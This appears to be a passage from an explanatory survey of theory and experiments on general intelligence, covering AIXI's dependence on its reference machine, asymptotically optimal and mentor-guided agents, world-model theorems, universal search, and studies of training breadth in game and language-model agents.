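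Some versions of AIXI therefore score as close as we like to the lowest possible intelligence, even when an ordinary machine defines the score. We can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action for ever and rewards any other. AIXI then scores near 0, and agents that start with a different action score near 1. On a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing scores close to the highest possible intelligence.

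Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and few people would choose one deliberately, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes them. One could require that the machine and a standard machine each need only a short program to imitate the other, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines mathematically and did not succeed.

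Dominance doesn't distinguish between agents either. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy is when the environments include all computable ones. Suppose a rival does better than some policy in at least one environment. At some point the two must act differently after the same history. Some environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent does what the original policy does, and 0 for ever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the original policy.

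When guessing digits, a patched predictor can go back to its old guesses once the new pattern breaks, but an agent that tries something new may already be in a trap by the time it notices that it was wrong. So if we count all the reward an agent collects from the start, every improvement in one environment reduces its reward in another.

AIXI is also defined as separate from its environment, although real agents are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, including other agents that are predicting them. The two-door argument applies to these agents too, because it depends only on the first choice.

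### Doing as well as possible from here

Because traps can make an early mistake permanent, theorists have looked for a weaker standard that an agent could meet in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares the agent's future reward with the best that any agent could still achieve from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two shrinks to zero in every environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time does. The weaker version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up shrinks to zero.

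Neither standard penalises an agent for falling into a trap. An agent that has gone through the wrong door earns 0 for ever, but any other agent in that room would too, so its gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and regard it as unavoidable.

No agent with a fixed, non-random policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least if a program can calculate how much weight the agent gives each future step. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" choices. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a run of three can count as long. Now take a second environment that is identical until the agent has stopped making such runs, after which three "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1 for ever. The agent sees the same rewards as before,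 so it makes the same choices and never discovers the larger reward. It gets at most 1/2, although at least 3/4 was available.

They also prove that no computable agent of this kind meets even the weak standard. The proof uses a version of Putnam's construction, in which the environment runs the agent's program to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other.

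Whether an incomputable agent can be weakly optimal depends on how far ahead it looks. If it gives each step a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before, a weakly optimal agent exists. This agent acts as if the true environment were the first in a list of all computable environments that fits its record. At step t it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. The bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million steps, but they keep occurring and get longer over time. No weakly optimal agent exists if agents become more far-sighted with age, so that at step t half the weight they give to future rewards falls after step 2t. In some environments, an agent can then find the best reward only through an experiment as long as its life so far. No agent can keep running such experiments while the share of time it spends on mistakes shrinks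 to zero.

In 2015 Leike and Hutter still listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) described an agent, Inq, that achieves it in every computable environment, including random ones. The two results are compatible because Inq chooses some of its actions at random. The impossibility proof depends on there being a time after which the agent has definitely stopped exploring. An agent that acts partly at random can never stop exploring for good, even as its probability of exploring falls towards zero.

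Simply lowering the probability of exploring over time isn't enough in general, because an environment could offer chances to learn about it more and more rarely. Inq instead considers "expeditions" of every length and estimates how much each would change its beliefs about which environment it is in. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step of it. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the total probability of exploring falls to zero. But as long as an expedition would still be informative, Inq has a real chance of carrying it out. Eventually, Inq can accurately predict the result of any course of action as far ahead as it chooses to look.

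This requires that Inq's planning horizon does not keep growing, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent could succeed if its horizon did. Inq is also incomputable, and they report that the 2011 argument against computable agents extends to random ones. They tested an approximation of Inq in small grid worlds, where the agent had to find a cell that gave rewards. It did about as well as two earlier exploring agents on a 10-by-10 grid and better than one of them on a 20-by-20 grid.

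A simpler approach works if the list of environments is finite. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, consider agents that act on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the evidence. Such an agent eventually acts optimally at every step, since each outcome worse than it expected rules out a hypothesis. They add that a Bayesian agent may fail even when the list is finite and every environment on it has a positive weight.

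### The price of exploring enough

An agent can fall into a trap and still be asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent more or less has to look for traps to be asymptotically optimal.

Their main theorem concerns a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in an environment where no course of action can keep its reward close to the maximum for ever. With probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means that the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about approaches zero. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it would have almost no chance of destroying itself, even if it tried. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real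 world normally has many ways to come to harm.

The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent carried out some plan, such as jumping off a cliff, nine times and then never again despite endless opportunities. Its experience would fit a computable environment in which the tenth jump brings the maximum reward for ever. In that environment the agent would keep missing the best available outcome, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The same argument rules out stopping after any finite number of jumps. If each jump has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 of them is at most about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero.

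One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

The theorem does not establish when disaster will come, and it depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment. A designer who rules out worlds where the tenth jump off a cliff leads to paradise can build an agent that never jumps and fails only in those worlds. That trade seems easy to accept for cliffs, but it is harder when the dangerous action is unfamiliar and nobody knows whether to rule out the benefit or the harm. A similar theorem holds under the weak standard, except that destruction only has to stop being accessible at a regular frequency.

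Most theoretical work on learning agents assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, so that it can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues warn that an algorithm designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically where the assumption is false, because it rules out catastrophes.

The theorem need not apply to a Bayesian agent such as AIXI, because it may stop exploring. In one example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that the date never comes, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile, since its expected value is at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for the safe action. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103.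 Another attempt would then have an expected value of less than 0.46. The agent therefore takes the safe 1/2 for ever, even if the other action starts giving twice as much at step 1,000.

This agent isn't asymptotically optimal, but it may be acting sensibly, and the authors make the same point about AIXI where exploration is dangerous. But the agent's safety depends on its prior. An agent that thinks a cliff is unlikely to be harmful may jump at once, and a prior like Leike and Hutter's can stop an agent from trying harmless things.

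Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. The more it expects to learn by doing so, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor would, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor needn't be close to optimal. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

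Mentee restores a form of near-parity, though with its mentor rather than with a whole class of rivals. A mentor who already knows what lies behind the two doors can pass that knowledge on. One who doesn't know is no better placed than the agent, and one who takes reckless risks passes those on too. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so Mentee could still make an early mistake when it acts on its own beliefs.

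### What broad competence requires

If we set traps aside, we can ask what an agent must know to do well at many different tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent needs a model of its surroundings to reliably pursue long sequences of goals. Some researchers had hoped that agents could do without one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could get by on reacting to it.

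The agent acts in a single environment with a finite number of states, all visible to it. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It follows a non-random policy that takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as the steps in repairing a machine, or a choice between such sequences, such as "repair the machine or alert an engineer". The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent has an 80% chance of achieving a goal, an agent with δ = 0.1 must have at least a 72% chance.

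Their theorem is that anyone who can observe what such an agent does when given different goals can reconstruct the environment's probabilities. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The error in the reconstructed value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 50% and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points with 101 sub-goals and 0.75 with 10,001.

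The reconstruction works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door sometimes opens when pushed. We could ask the agent to make the door open either at most 30 times in 100 pushes or more than 30 times, and see which goal it pursues. A competent agent usually chooses the likelier one. If we repeat the question with other numbers, the point at which the agent switches goals indicates how often it expects the door to open. Its policy must therefore contain this information, whether or not anyone designed the agent to have a model. In experiments, the reconstruction also worked for agents that fell well short of the theorem's requirements.

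The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed at the next step, but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that observing even a perfect agent of this type gives no useful bounds on the environment's probabilities.

The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If an event's probability P is 1 in 1,000, then with 101 sub-goals and δ = 0.1, the reconstructed value could be anything from zero to nearly 6 in 1,000. An agent can therefore be competent without knowing whether a rare accident is possible. This ignorance is most dangerous where accidents are irreversible, a case the theorem excludes by assumption.

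This result covers many goals in one environment, so it doesn't show that an agent could be competent in every environment. It does mean that an agent has to learn broad competence separately wherever the probabilities differ noticeably, because those environments require different policies. An agent can't be good at long tasks in a new environment until it has learned how that environment works, unless it already knew.

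Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent has uniform competence of this kind over all goals. Under the same assumptions about the environment, they prove that for any suboptimal agent and any δ below 1, the agent's failure rate exceeds δ on some goal, possibly a very long one. Small shortfalls could add up over many stages. For example, an agent that succeeds at each stage 99% as often as the best possible agent has less than 1% of the best agent's chance of completing 459 such stages in a row.

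The proof covers less than their phrase "general agents are not universal" suggests. It applies to non-random agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal, without remembering how they got there. It also allows goals of any length. An agent that falls short of the best agent by one part in a million at each stage would need nearly 700,000 stages to drop to half the best agent's chance of success. So the result doesn't rule out an agent with a low failure rate on every goal that anyone would set, and it is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which fixes a maximum goal length.

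Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For an event with a probability of 50%, 100 sub-goals and a failure rate of 0.01 on the relevant goals, their method limits the error to about 0.8 percentage points. The general formula from Richens and colleagues allows 7.1 points, though they also show that the error falls faster when the failure rate is very small. The new method needs the true probability as an input, so the examiner must already know what the agent is being tested on. Its test goals also require many attempts at the same transition, so the agent must always be able to return to where it started.

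## Limits set by memory, time and data

Every physical learner has limited memory, time and data. Hassabis and LeCun's exchange in December 2025 was largely about how much these limits matter. LeCun had said on a podcast that human intelligence only seems general. For example, he argued, people play chess badly compared with machines because they can't explore or remember enough lines of play. As The Decoder reported, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". In his view, human brains and foundation models (large AI models that people adapt to many tasks) are approximate Turing machines. A Turing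 machine is a mathematical model of a computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape for memory.

Goldfeder and colleagues take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments. They take Hassabis's general intelligence to mean being able to adapt to any computable task, given enough time and resources. They say people have neither.

### Counting what a brain could compute

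LeCun supports his side with a counting argument. Suppose a brain receives a million yes-or-no signals, roughly one for each nerve fibre from an eye, and has to detect whether they show a certain pattern. There are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, a number with about 301,000 digits. The answer for each input can be yes or no, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions. Describing a brain with 100 trillion connections takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, at 32 bits per connection. The brain therefore has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) settings, and it can't compute more functions than it has settings, however it learns.

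The arithmetic is right, and it works with far fewer than a million inputs. The three features of the oatmeal bowls gave eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to label them. Fifty-two features would give 4.5 × 10^15 kinds, more than the number of bits in the brain, so the brain could represent at most one labelling in 2^(1.3 × 10^15).

But the same is true of every physical device. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe stored one bit, some functions of just 266 features still wouldn't fit in that memory. The share of functions covered is practically zero for a pocket calculator, a brain and the largest computer anyone could build, so we can't use the count to judge which of them is most general.

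Almost all the functions left out also have no pattern to learn, for the same reason that almost all long strings have none. Even a learner with enough memory to store one of these functions would have to see nearly every kind of bowl, because it could not infer the remaining labels from those it had seen. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly argue that most functions that fit a given set of observations look random to us on the remaining inputs, because no computation we could feasibly run would find a pattern there.

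Functions that have a pattern are much rarer. Fewer than 2^1,001 functions have programs of 1,000 bits or less, and a brain has far more possible settings than that. So there are enough settings for each of these functions, but a brain may still be unable to compute them all, because many settings may compute the same function, and a short program may need more time or working memory than a brain has.

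Chess is a better example of this than the count. The rules are simple and ordinary computers play far better than any person, so people are missing something learnable. A person could in principle carry out a chess program by hand, but at a minute per position, a million positions would take nearly two years. Hassabis answers that the former world champion Magnus Carlsen has finite memory and limited time to decide on a move, and that people have done remarkable things, including inventing chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The gap in human ability is real, but the invention of chess does show that people can go well beyond the tasks they evolved for.

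Someone might object that a learner needn't get every input right. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained every possible network of two small sizes on every yes-or-no function of three or four inputs. For four inputs, that meant 4,096 networks and 65,536 functions. Most networks learned only a small number of functions perfectly, but most reached high accuracy on the majority of the functions. A few learned nearly all functions perfectly.

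Tolerating errors helps less as the number of inputs grows. If we allow a brain to mislabel one kind of bowl in ten, each setting covers many more functions. But the number of features needed to exceed its capacity rises only from 52 to 53, because getting 90% of an arbitrary function's labels right still takes about half as much memory as getting them all right.

Data can set a tighter limit than memory. Someone who got one yes-or-no answer every second for 80 years would receive about 2.5 billion bits. By LeCun's count, specifying one setting of the brain takes more than a million times as many. People also learn from unlabelled sights and sounds, which give them far more data. Even so, a learner with limited experience can't reach most of the settings its memory allows.

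### Running a program and finding one

LeCun's count assumes a fixed memory, whereas Hassabis allows memory to grow, so their claims don't contradict each other. A separate problem is that Hassabis moves from what a machine can compute to what it can learn. A universal computer can run any program that somebody gives it, but a learner has to find a suitable program from data.

Putnam's construction shows that this difference matters even with unlimited resources. Each computable sequence has some learner that masters it, and a universal computer could run that learner, but no single computable learner masters them all. Hassabis's statement is therefore true if it means that a universal computer could run a suitable learner for each sequence, but false if it means that one learner could master every sequence. A weaker version of the second claim does hold, since Legg's short learner masters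 every sequence that some program can produce within a fixed time limit.

He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, examine how a learner with finitely many rules could handle inputs much longer than any it has met. They compare two ways to reverse a string of symbols. One learner files each symbol under its position. If its training strings had at most 40 symbols, nothing in its training determines what it should do at position 41. The other learner moves a counter up one step for each symbol it hears. When it answers, it recalls the symbol it last heard at the counter's current value, then moves the counter down.

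The second learner uses the counter only to check whether two values are the same. Its next action depends on whether it is listening or answering, which symbol it hears and which symbol it has recalled. Strings two symbols long include all eight combinations of these, so a longer string needs more memory but no new rule.

He and Wu prove that for any learner that uses position while it answers, there is another that behaves identically throughout training but differs on some longer input. For learners that rely only on sameness tests and have a fixed number of internal states and possible records, there is some training length such that any of them that is right on all inputs up to that length is right on every input its memory can hold.

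One experimental learner had a memory built from counters that run in cycles, and training changed only the part that controls them. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, it solved five tasks, including binary addition, that reportedly no LSTM or Transformer (two standard types of neural network) solves. Another version, trained on strings of at most five symbols, reversed a string of a million symbols without error once it was given larger cycles.

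A memory limit can cause errors even when the learner's rule is correct. If the cycles can distinguish 1,000 moments, the first 1,000 symbols of the learner's reversed string are correct. After that, it retrieves symbols from the wrong moments, and on random bits these are right half the time. Its accuracy on a 2,000-bit string is therefore 75%. Larger cycles remove the errors without further training.

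This is good support for Hassabis's idea that a finite system can have a general skill whose reach grows with its memory. But He and Wu chose a memory that suits these tasks, which is a strong inductive bias. They also note that a controller with many spare states could count the symbols in short strings and change its answers for longer ones. Ruling this out would take more training data. More memory also doesn't always make up for a lack of time. Their machine can't multiply two numbers bit by bit as the bits arrive, however many counters it has, but it can multiply them if it gets extra time.

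### Dividing finite energy among many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues give another argument for specialisation. A learner that puts a finite amount of energy into a finite set of tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the second learner's energy per task approaches zero. They conclude that an AI that can do anything computable is not feasible.

If a learner divides its energy equally, every task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. It could instead spend half on the first task, a quarter on the second and so on. Every task would then get something, and the first ten would get 99.9% of the total, but tasks far down the list would get too little to be of use. If every task needs at least a thousandth of the energy, no division can cover more than 1,000 tasks.

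That stronger version still assumes that the learner needs separate resources for each task. A learner with a million bits of memory can learn 1,000 unrelated tasks if each takes 1,000 bits. But if 900 of those bits are the same for every task, it can store them once and use the rest of its memory to learn 9,991 tasks. If the tasks differ only in their inputs, as sums do, one procedure covers all of them. Someone who has learned to add uses a little energy on each sum that comes up, rather than setting energy aside for every possible sum.

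The weighting of tasks also matters for one of the definitions they reject. They argue that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is not feasible because it covers all computable environments. But that measure gives environments with longer programs much less weight, and the total weight is finite, so some finite set of environments accounts for 99% of it. An agent that did well enough in that set could in principle score close to the maximum while failing in infinitely many other environments. The set might still be too large or too difficult for any real agent, but showing this would require an estimate of the resources needed, which the energy argument doesn't provide.

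Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can help each other. They add that other tasks compete for a model's capacity or pull its training in conflicting directions, and that a specialist can avoid these problems. They doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry could fold proteins as well as a specialist, unless it specialised internally. In the example with a million bits, a learner that dropped every task but one would free nearly all its memory. That would help if the remaining task could use the extra bits, but not if the task were adding whole numbers, because a short procedure already gets every answer right.

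They also count models that send each query to a particular part of the network as specialised, since only some of the model's parameters work on each task. One could equally call the whole system general, because it handles all the tasks. Either way, the parts take up memory, which limits how many unrelated tasks the system can handle. But this limit applies to the whole collection and needn't make the system worse at each task.

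### Speed of learning as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They think this is more practical than testing skills one by one, because the list of possible skills never ends.

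The proposal is closer to Hassabis's position than the tone of the exchange suggests. He defends the ability to learn many things, not the possession of every skill at once, and the proposal also focuses on learning ability. It differs in rejecting the word "general" for that ability and in emphasising how long learning takes, which the phrase "given enough time" leaves out. This correction is important because a learner that needs a thousand years to acquire a skill can hardly be said to have it in practice.

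Measuring speed still requires a way to combine results across tasks. Suppose one learner picks up task X in an hour and task Y in 100 hours, and another takes ten hours for each. If the tasks are equally common, the second is faster on average, at 10 hours against 50.5. If 95% of tasks are like X, the first is faster, at just under six hours. The proposal covers only tasks that have utility, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to define utility, so it still lacks a way to weight the tasks.

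Learning speed can be measured by the number of examples a learner needs or by the computing time it takes. One learner might master a task from ten examples after a month of computation, while another needs 10,000 examples but finishes in a minute. The first is better when data are scarce, and the second when decisions are urgent. Speed also depends on what a learner already knows. A system that has practised hundreds of card games may learn a new one quickly without being quick to learn anything else.

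### Trying every program

Another question is how quickly a single method could solve problems of every kind. There is a surprisingly strong result for problems whose answers are easy to check. It comes from universal search, a method described in the early 1970s by Levin, who also redefined Solomonoff induction.

Finding two factors of a large number can be very hard, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. Universal search runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they output. A program ℓ bits long gets 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, which matches its weight in Solomonoff induction. If an ℓ-bit program finds the answer within t steps, including the time to check it, universal search finishes in about 2^ℓ × t steps. It can't start infinitely many programs at once, so it starts longer ones later, which adds only a small constant factor.

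Universal search is at most a constant factor slower than the fastest program for the problem, even if nobody knows that program exists. The factor depends on the length of that program, not on the size of the problem.

The difficulty is the size of the factor. For a 20-bit program it is about a million, so a one-second solution would take 12 days. For a 40-bit program, a one-second solution would take about 35,000 years. Useful programs are usually much longer than 40 bits.

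Universal search's guarantee may have little practical use. Suppose the usual method for some problem takes 2^n steps on an input of size n, and an undiscovered program takes only n². If that program is 20 bits long, universal search is faster than the usual method from about n = 30. If it is 1,000 bits long, universal search is faster only from about n = 1,020. The guarantee still holds, but both methods then take more than 10^307 steps, too many for anyone ever to run.

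Universal search limits how much faster a rival can be. With Solomonoff induction, a rival with a 20-bit program can do better by at most 20 bits of loss, but with universal search the same rival can be a million times faster. Keeping up with a large class of rivals therefore adds few prediction errors but can take far more computation.

Universal search also requires a way to check answers. We can confirm that a route is shorter than 100 kilometres by adding up the distances, but this doesn't tell us whether it is the shortest. We can't check a forecast of tomorrow's breakfast today, so universal search can't pick the right forecaster in advance.

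Prior knowledge can reduce the factor, because a short name is enough to identify a program that is already in a library. With 20 bits we can name any one of about a million stored programs, and the search then amounts to trying them all. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that, with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Without infinite computation, later generations needed the knowledge people had built up since Plato's time.

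Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that a learner with limited resources builds up its inductive bias over time, because it has to keep finding new candidate programs, while an ideal learner can commit to a mixture of all programs from the start. Repeatedly patching a mixture against Putnam's construction doesn't help, because the construction still works against the patched mixture and the computing time increases drastically. They therefore describe a trade-off between saving time and saving data, which they leave to other work.

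### Planning problems with no known shortcut

Some problems are hard for every known method, whether general or specialised. In one standard form of planning, a list of yes-or-no facts describes the world, each action has conditions and effects, and the planner has to find actions that lead to a goal. With n facts there can be 2^n states, so a problem with a short description can need a very long solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, 64 discs take at least 1.8 × 10^19 moves, or about 585 billion years at one move a second.

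The Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for the next move, but in other planning problems it can be hard to tell whether any plan exists. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Tom Bylander, which showed that such planning is intractable in the worst case. This means that, on assumptions most computer scientists accept, no method can always keep its running time within a fixed power of the problem's size. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite work by Michael Littman and others (1998) that found similar barriers when actions have uncertain results. Both results concern the hardest problems of each size, so they don't show that typical problems are hard.

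Goldfeder and colleagues conclude only that broad generality "has no reason to be computationally cheap". They argue that a specialist can avoid the worst cases by restricting the environments and goals it deals with. For example, a planner for a single warehouse can rely on the shelves not moving.

A general planner could use the same fact if it recognised that it was in a warehouse. If it isn't sure, it can run several specialised methods side by side. Running ten methods this way takes at most about ten times as long as running the best one alone. These results are strong evidence against a planner that solves every problem quickly, but much weaker evidence that a general planner must fall far behind specialists, because the specialists have no fast method for the worst cases either.

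### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* to have proved that building an AI with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that their proof fails.

In the proof, an imaginary engineer called Dr. Ingenia can draw examples of how people behave in various circumstances. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses suitable behaviour more often than a random choice would. The required margin can be small, such as one in 10,000 for a 100-bit input, and she doesn't have to find such a program every time. If even this task were intractable, there would be little hope of learning to imitate people closely.

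The proof relies on a problem that theorists already knew to be hard. The task is to decide from labelled examples whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a guarantee that one of these is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own problem, we could solve this one quickly by running her method on the examples and checking whether it found a program that beat chance. She therefore can't have such a method.

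Guerzhoy objects that this step needs the method to work on any examples a program can generate quickly. The conclusion is about examples of human behaviour, which are a special case. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have a structure that random images lack. A method might succeed by exploiting these regularities and still fail on the artificial examples in the hard problem.

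He shows the gap by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks do it successfully. We could even use it to "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

The result does not set a lower limit on the difficulty of learning from people. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that the real problem could only be harder than theirs, because their set-up was idealised in the engineer's favour. But as Guerzhoy points out, they also made the problem harder by requiring her to deal with every such source of examples.

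One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are unlearnable. One objection is that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper. If the examples include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. If the examples leave out a secret key used to encode a message, learning is impossible, but that isn't an interesting failure. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" precisely and allow for learners with an inductive bias that suits human behaviour.

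His objection is convincing, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. The proof also bears on a different question, because it implies that no fast learner can handle every source of examples, even where a short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly and examples are plentiful. The source here is fixed, unlike the sequence in Putnam's construction, which opposes the learner at each step. A learner with unlimited time could find the right program by trying all the short ones. The result is a serious obstacle to complete coverage by any learner that people could run, though it doesn't show how often such sources occur outside cryptography.

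### Generalists that call on specialists

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong called the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting in themselves, because we only need a learner to succeed in most environments. But he wondered whether, even in those environments, a generalist's performance might be "pitifully inadequate" compared with a specialist's.

He illustrated this with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of its scores, so a very low score in one area greatly reduces its power. Suppose systems with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised system is the most powerful, even though the formula penalises weaknesses.

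Combining specialists might help less than expected. If (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) combined perfectly, they would score (100, 100, 5) and have a power of 50,000. Armstrong imagines that they instead interfere with each other and end up at (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than the 2,500 each had alone. He invented all these numbers, so they illustrate how specialists could win but are not evidence that they do.

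He also suggested replies himself. A generalist could be a network of specialists, or a system that is very good at writing programs for particular jobs. A commenter proposed that the nearest thing to general intelligence might be a module that acquires skills by producing a specialised module for each new domain. Another pointed out that people became chemical engineers and programmers before evolution had produced specialists in either. This suggests that making a general learner and letting it specialise can work well in a new field.

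Armstrong's post also mentions that people would be hopeless at predicting a randomly chosen, complicated Turing machine. One reply was that nothing with limited computing power could do this. The same objection applies to LeCun's count, because failing at a task that no possible learner can do doesn't make a general learner worse than its rivals.

A generalist can call on specialists with little overhead if each task clearly belongs to one of them. Naming one specialist out of a million takes only 20 bits, and the chosen one then works as well as it would alone. But the generalist still has to store or reach all of them and recognise which one it needs. If it builds a specialist instead, it needs time and data to train it. Relying on specialists therefore mainly increases the memory and preparation required, and has less effect on the quality of the final result.

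Tasks that need several abilities at once are harder to divide among specialists. In the discussion of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, one commenter noted that good methods exist for combining forecasters that predict the same thing. A question in another comment was how a program for social interaction should work with one that predicts the stock market. Another example was an expedition like Columbus's, where someone has to divide their time between raising money from royalty, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. Specialists could advise on each part, but someone would still have to decide whether to spend another week at court or with the ships.

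## Experiments that widen the range of tasks

Researchers can test the effect of breadth by training copies of one model on different numbers of tasks. They can then compare how well the copies handle tasks left out of their training, and check whether extra tasks make a model worse at the ones it already had. In most of the recent experiments below, wider training helped with new tasks of a similar type. The best estimate of how much it harms performance on existing tasks comes from language models that learn many languages. The harm is real but smaller than we would expect from the finite-energy argument.

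### From game levels to reasoning problems

The early experiments used video games. Procgen, which OpenAI researchers released in 2019, has 16 simple games with procedurally generated levels, so an agent can train on some levels and be tested on others. Agents trained on a few hundred levels often did much worse on new ones, and in some games they needed about 10,000 levels before the gap closed. The test levels still came from the same game as the training levels. DeepMind's XLand (2021) also generated the games' goals. After playing about 700,000 different games in a simulated 3D world, its final agents earned at least some reward in nearly all the newly generated games DeepMind tested them on.

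In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with language models. They built 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates problems of one type, such as sorting a list or completing a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, in this case for correct answers.

They picked 50 test environments at random and took 50 problems from each. From the rest they formed collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 training environments, each containing all the smaller ones. They trained four models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on each collection. For all four models, larger collections led to higher accuracy on the test environments.

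This is good evidence that variety helped, rather than quantity. The training set-up was the same each time, and one environment can generate unlimited problems, so the model trained on a single environment never ran out of new ones. The model trained on 256 environments spent on average only 1/256 of its training on each, but still did better on new environments.

Accuracy depends on how the problems' difficulty is set as well as on the number of environments. In the main method, each environment makes its problems harder once the model gets 90% of the current hardest ones right. When Zeng and colleagues replaced this with a fixed range of difficulties in the same 256 environments, accuracy was lower, even though the fixed range included every level the models had reached.

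They also took a model that had stopped improving on a collection of about 136,000 problems, trained it on all 400 environments, and tested it on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic. The new training raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 hours of processor time, while continuing the old training for 3,600 hours raised it by 0.49 points. The benchmarks are less similar to the training problems than the 50 held-out environments, so the transfer is more impressive. But the two kinds of training differed in their problems and how they set difficulty, as well as in breadth, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from breadth.

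"Held-out" here means only that the reinforcement learning did not include those problems. The models had already been trained on a great deal of text, which may well have included explanations of sorting and Sudoku. The experiment can't show whether training on other puzzles taught them new skills or made them better at using skills they already had.

### Agents that use tools and write code

*Agent-World* (2026) describes a larger experiment with agents that use software tools. The number of training environments rose in steps from 0 to 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978. The tests covered database work, web search, requests that take several exchanges, and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with large gains up to 500 environments and smaller ones after that.

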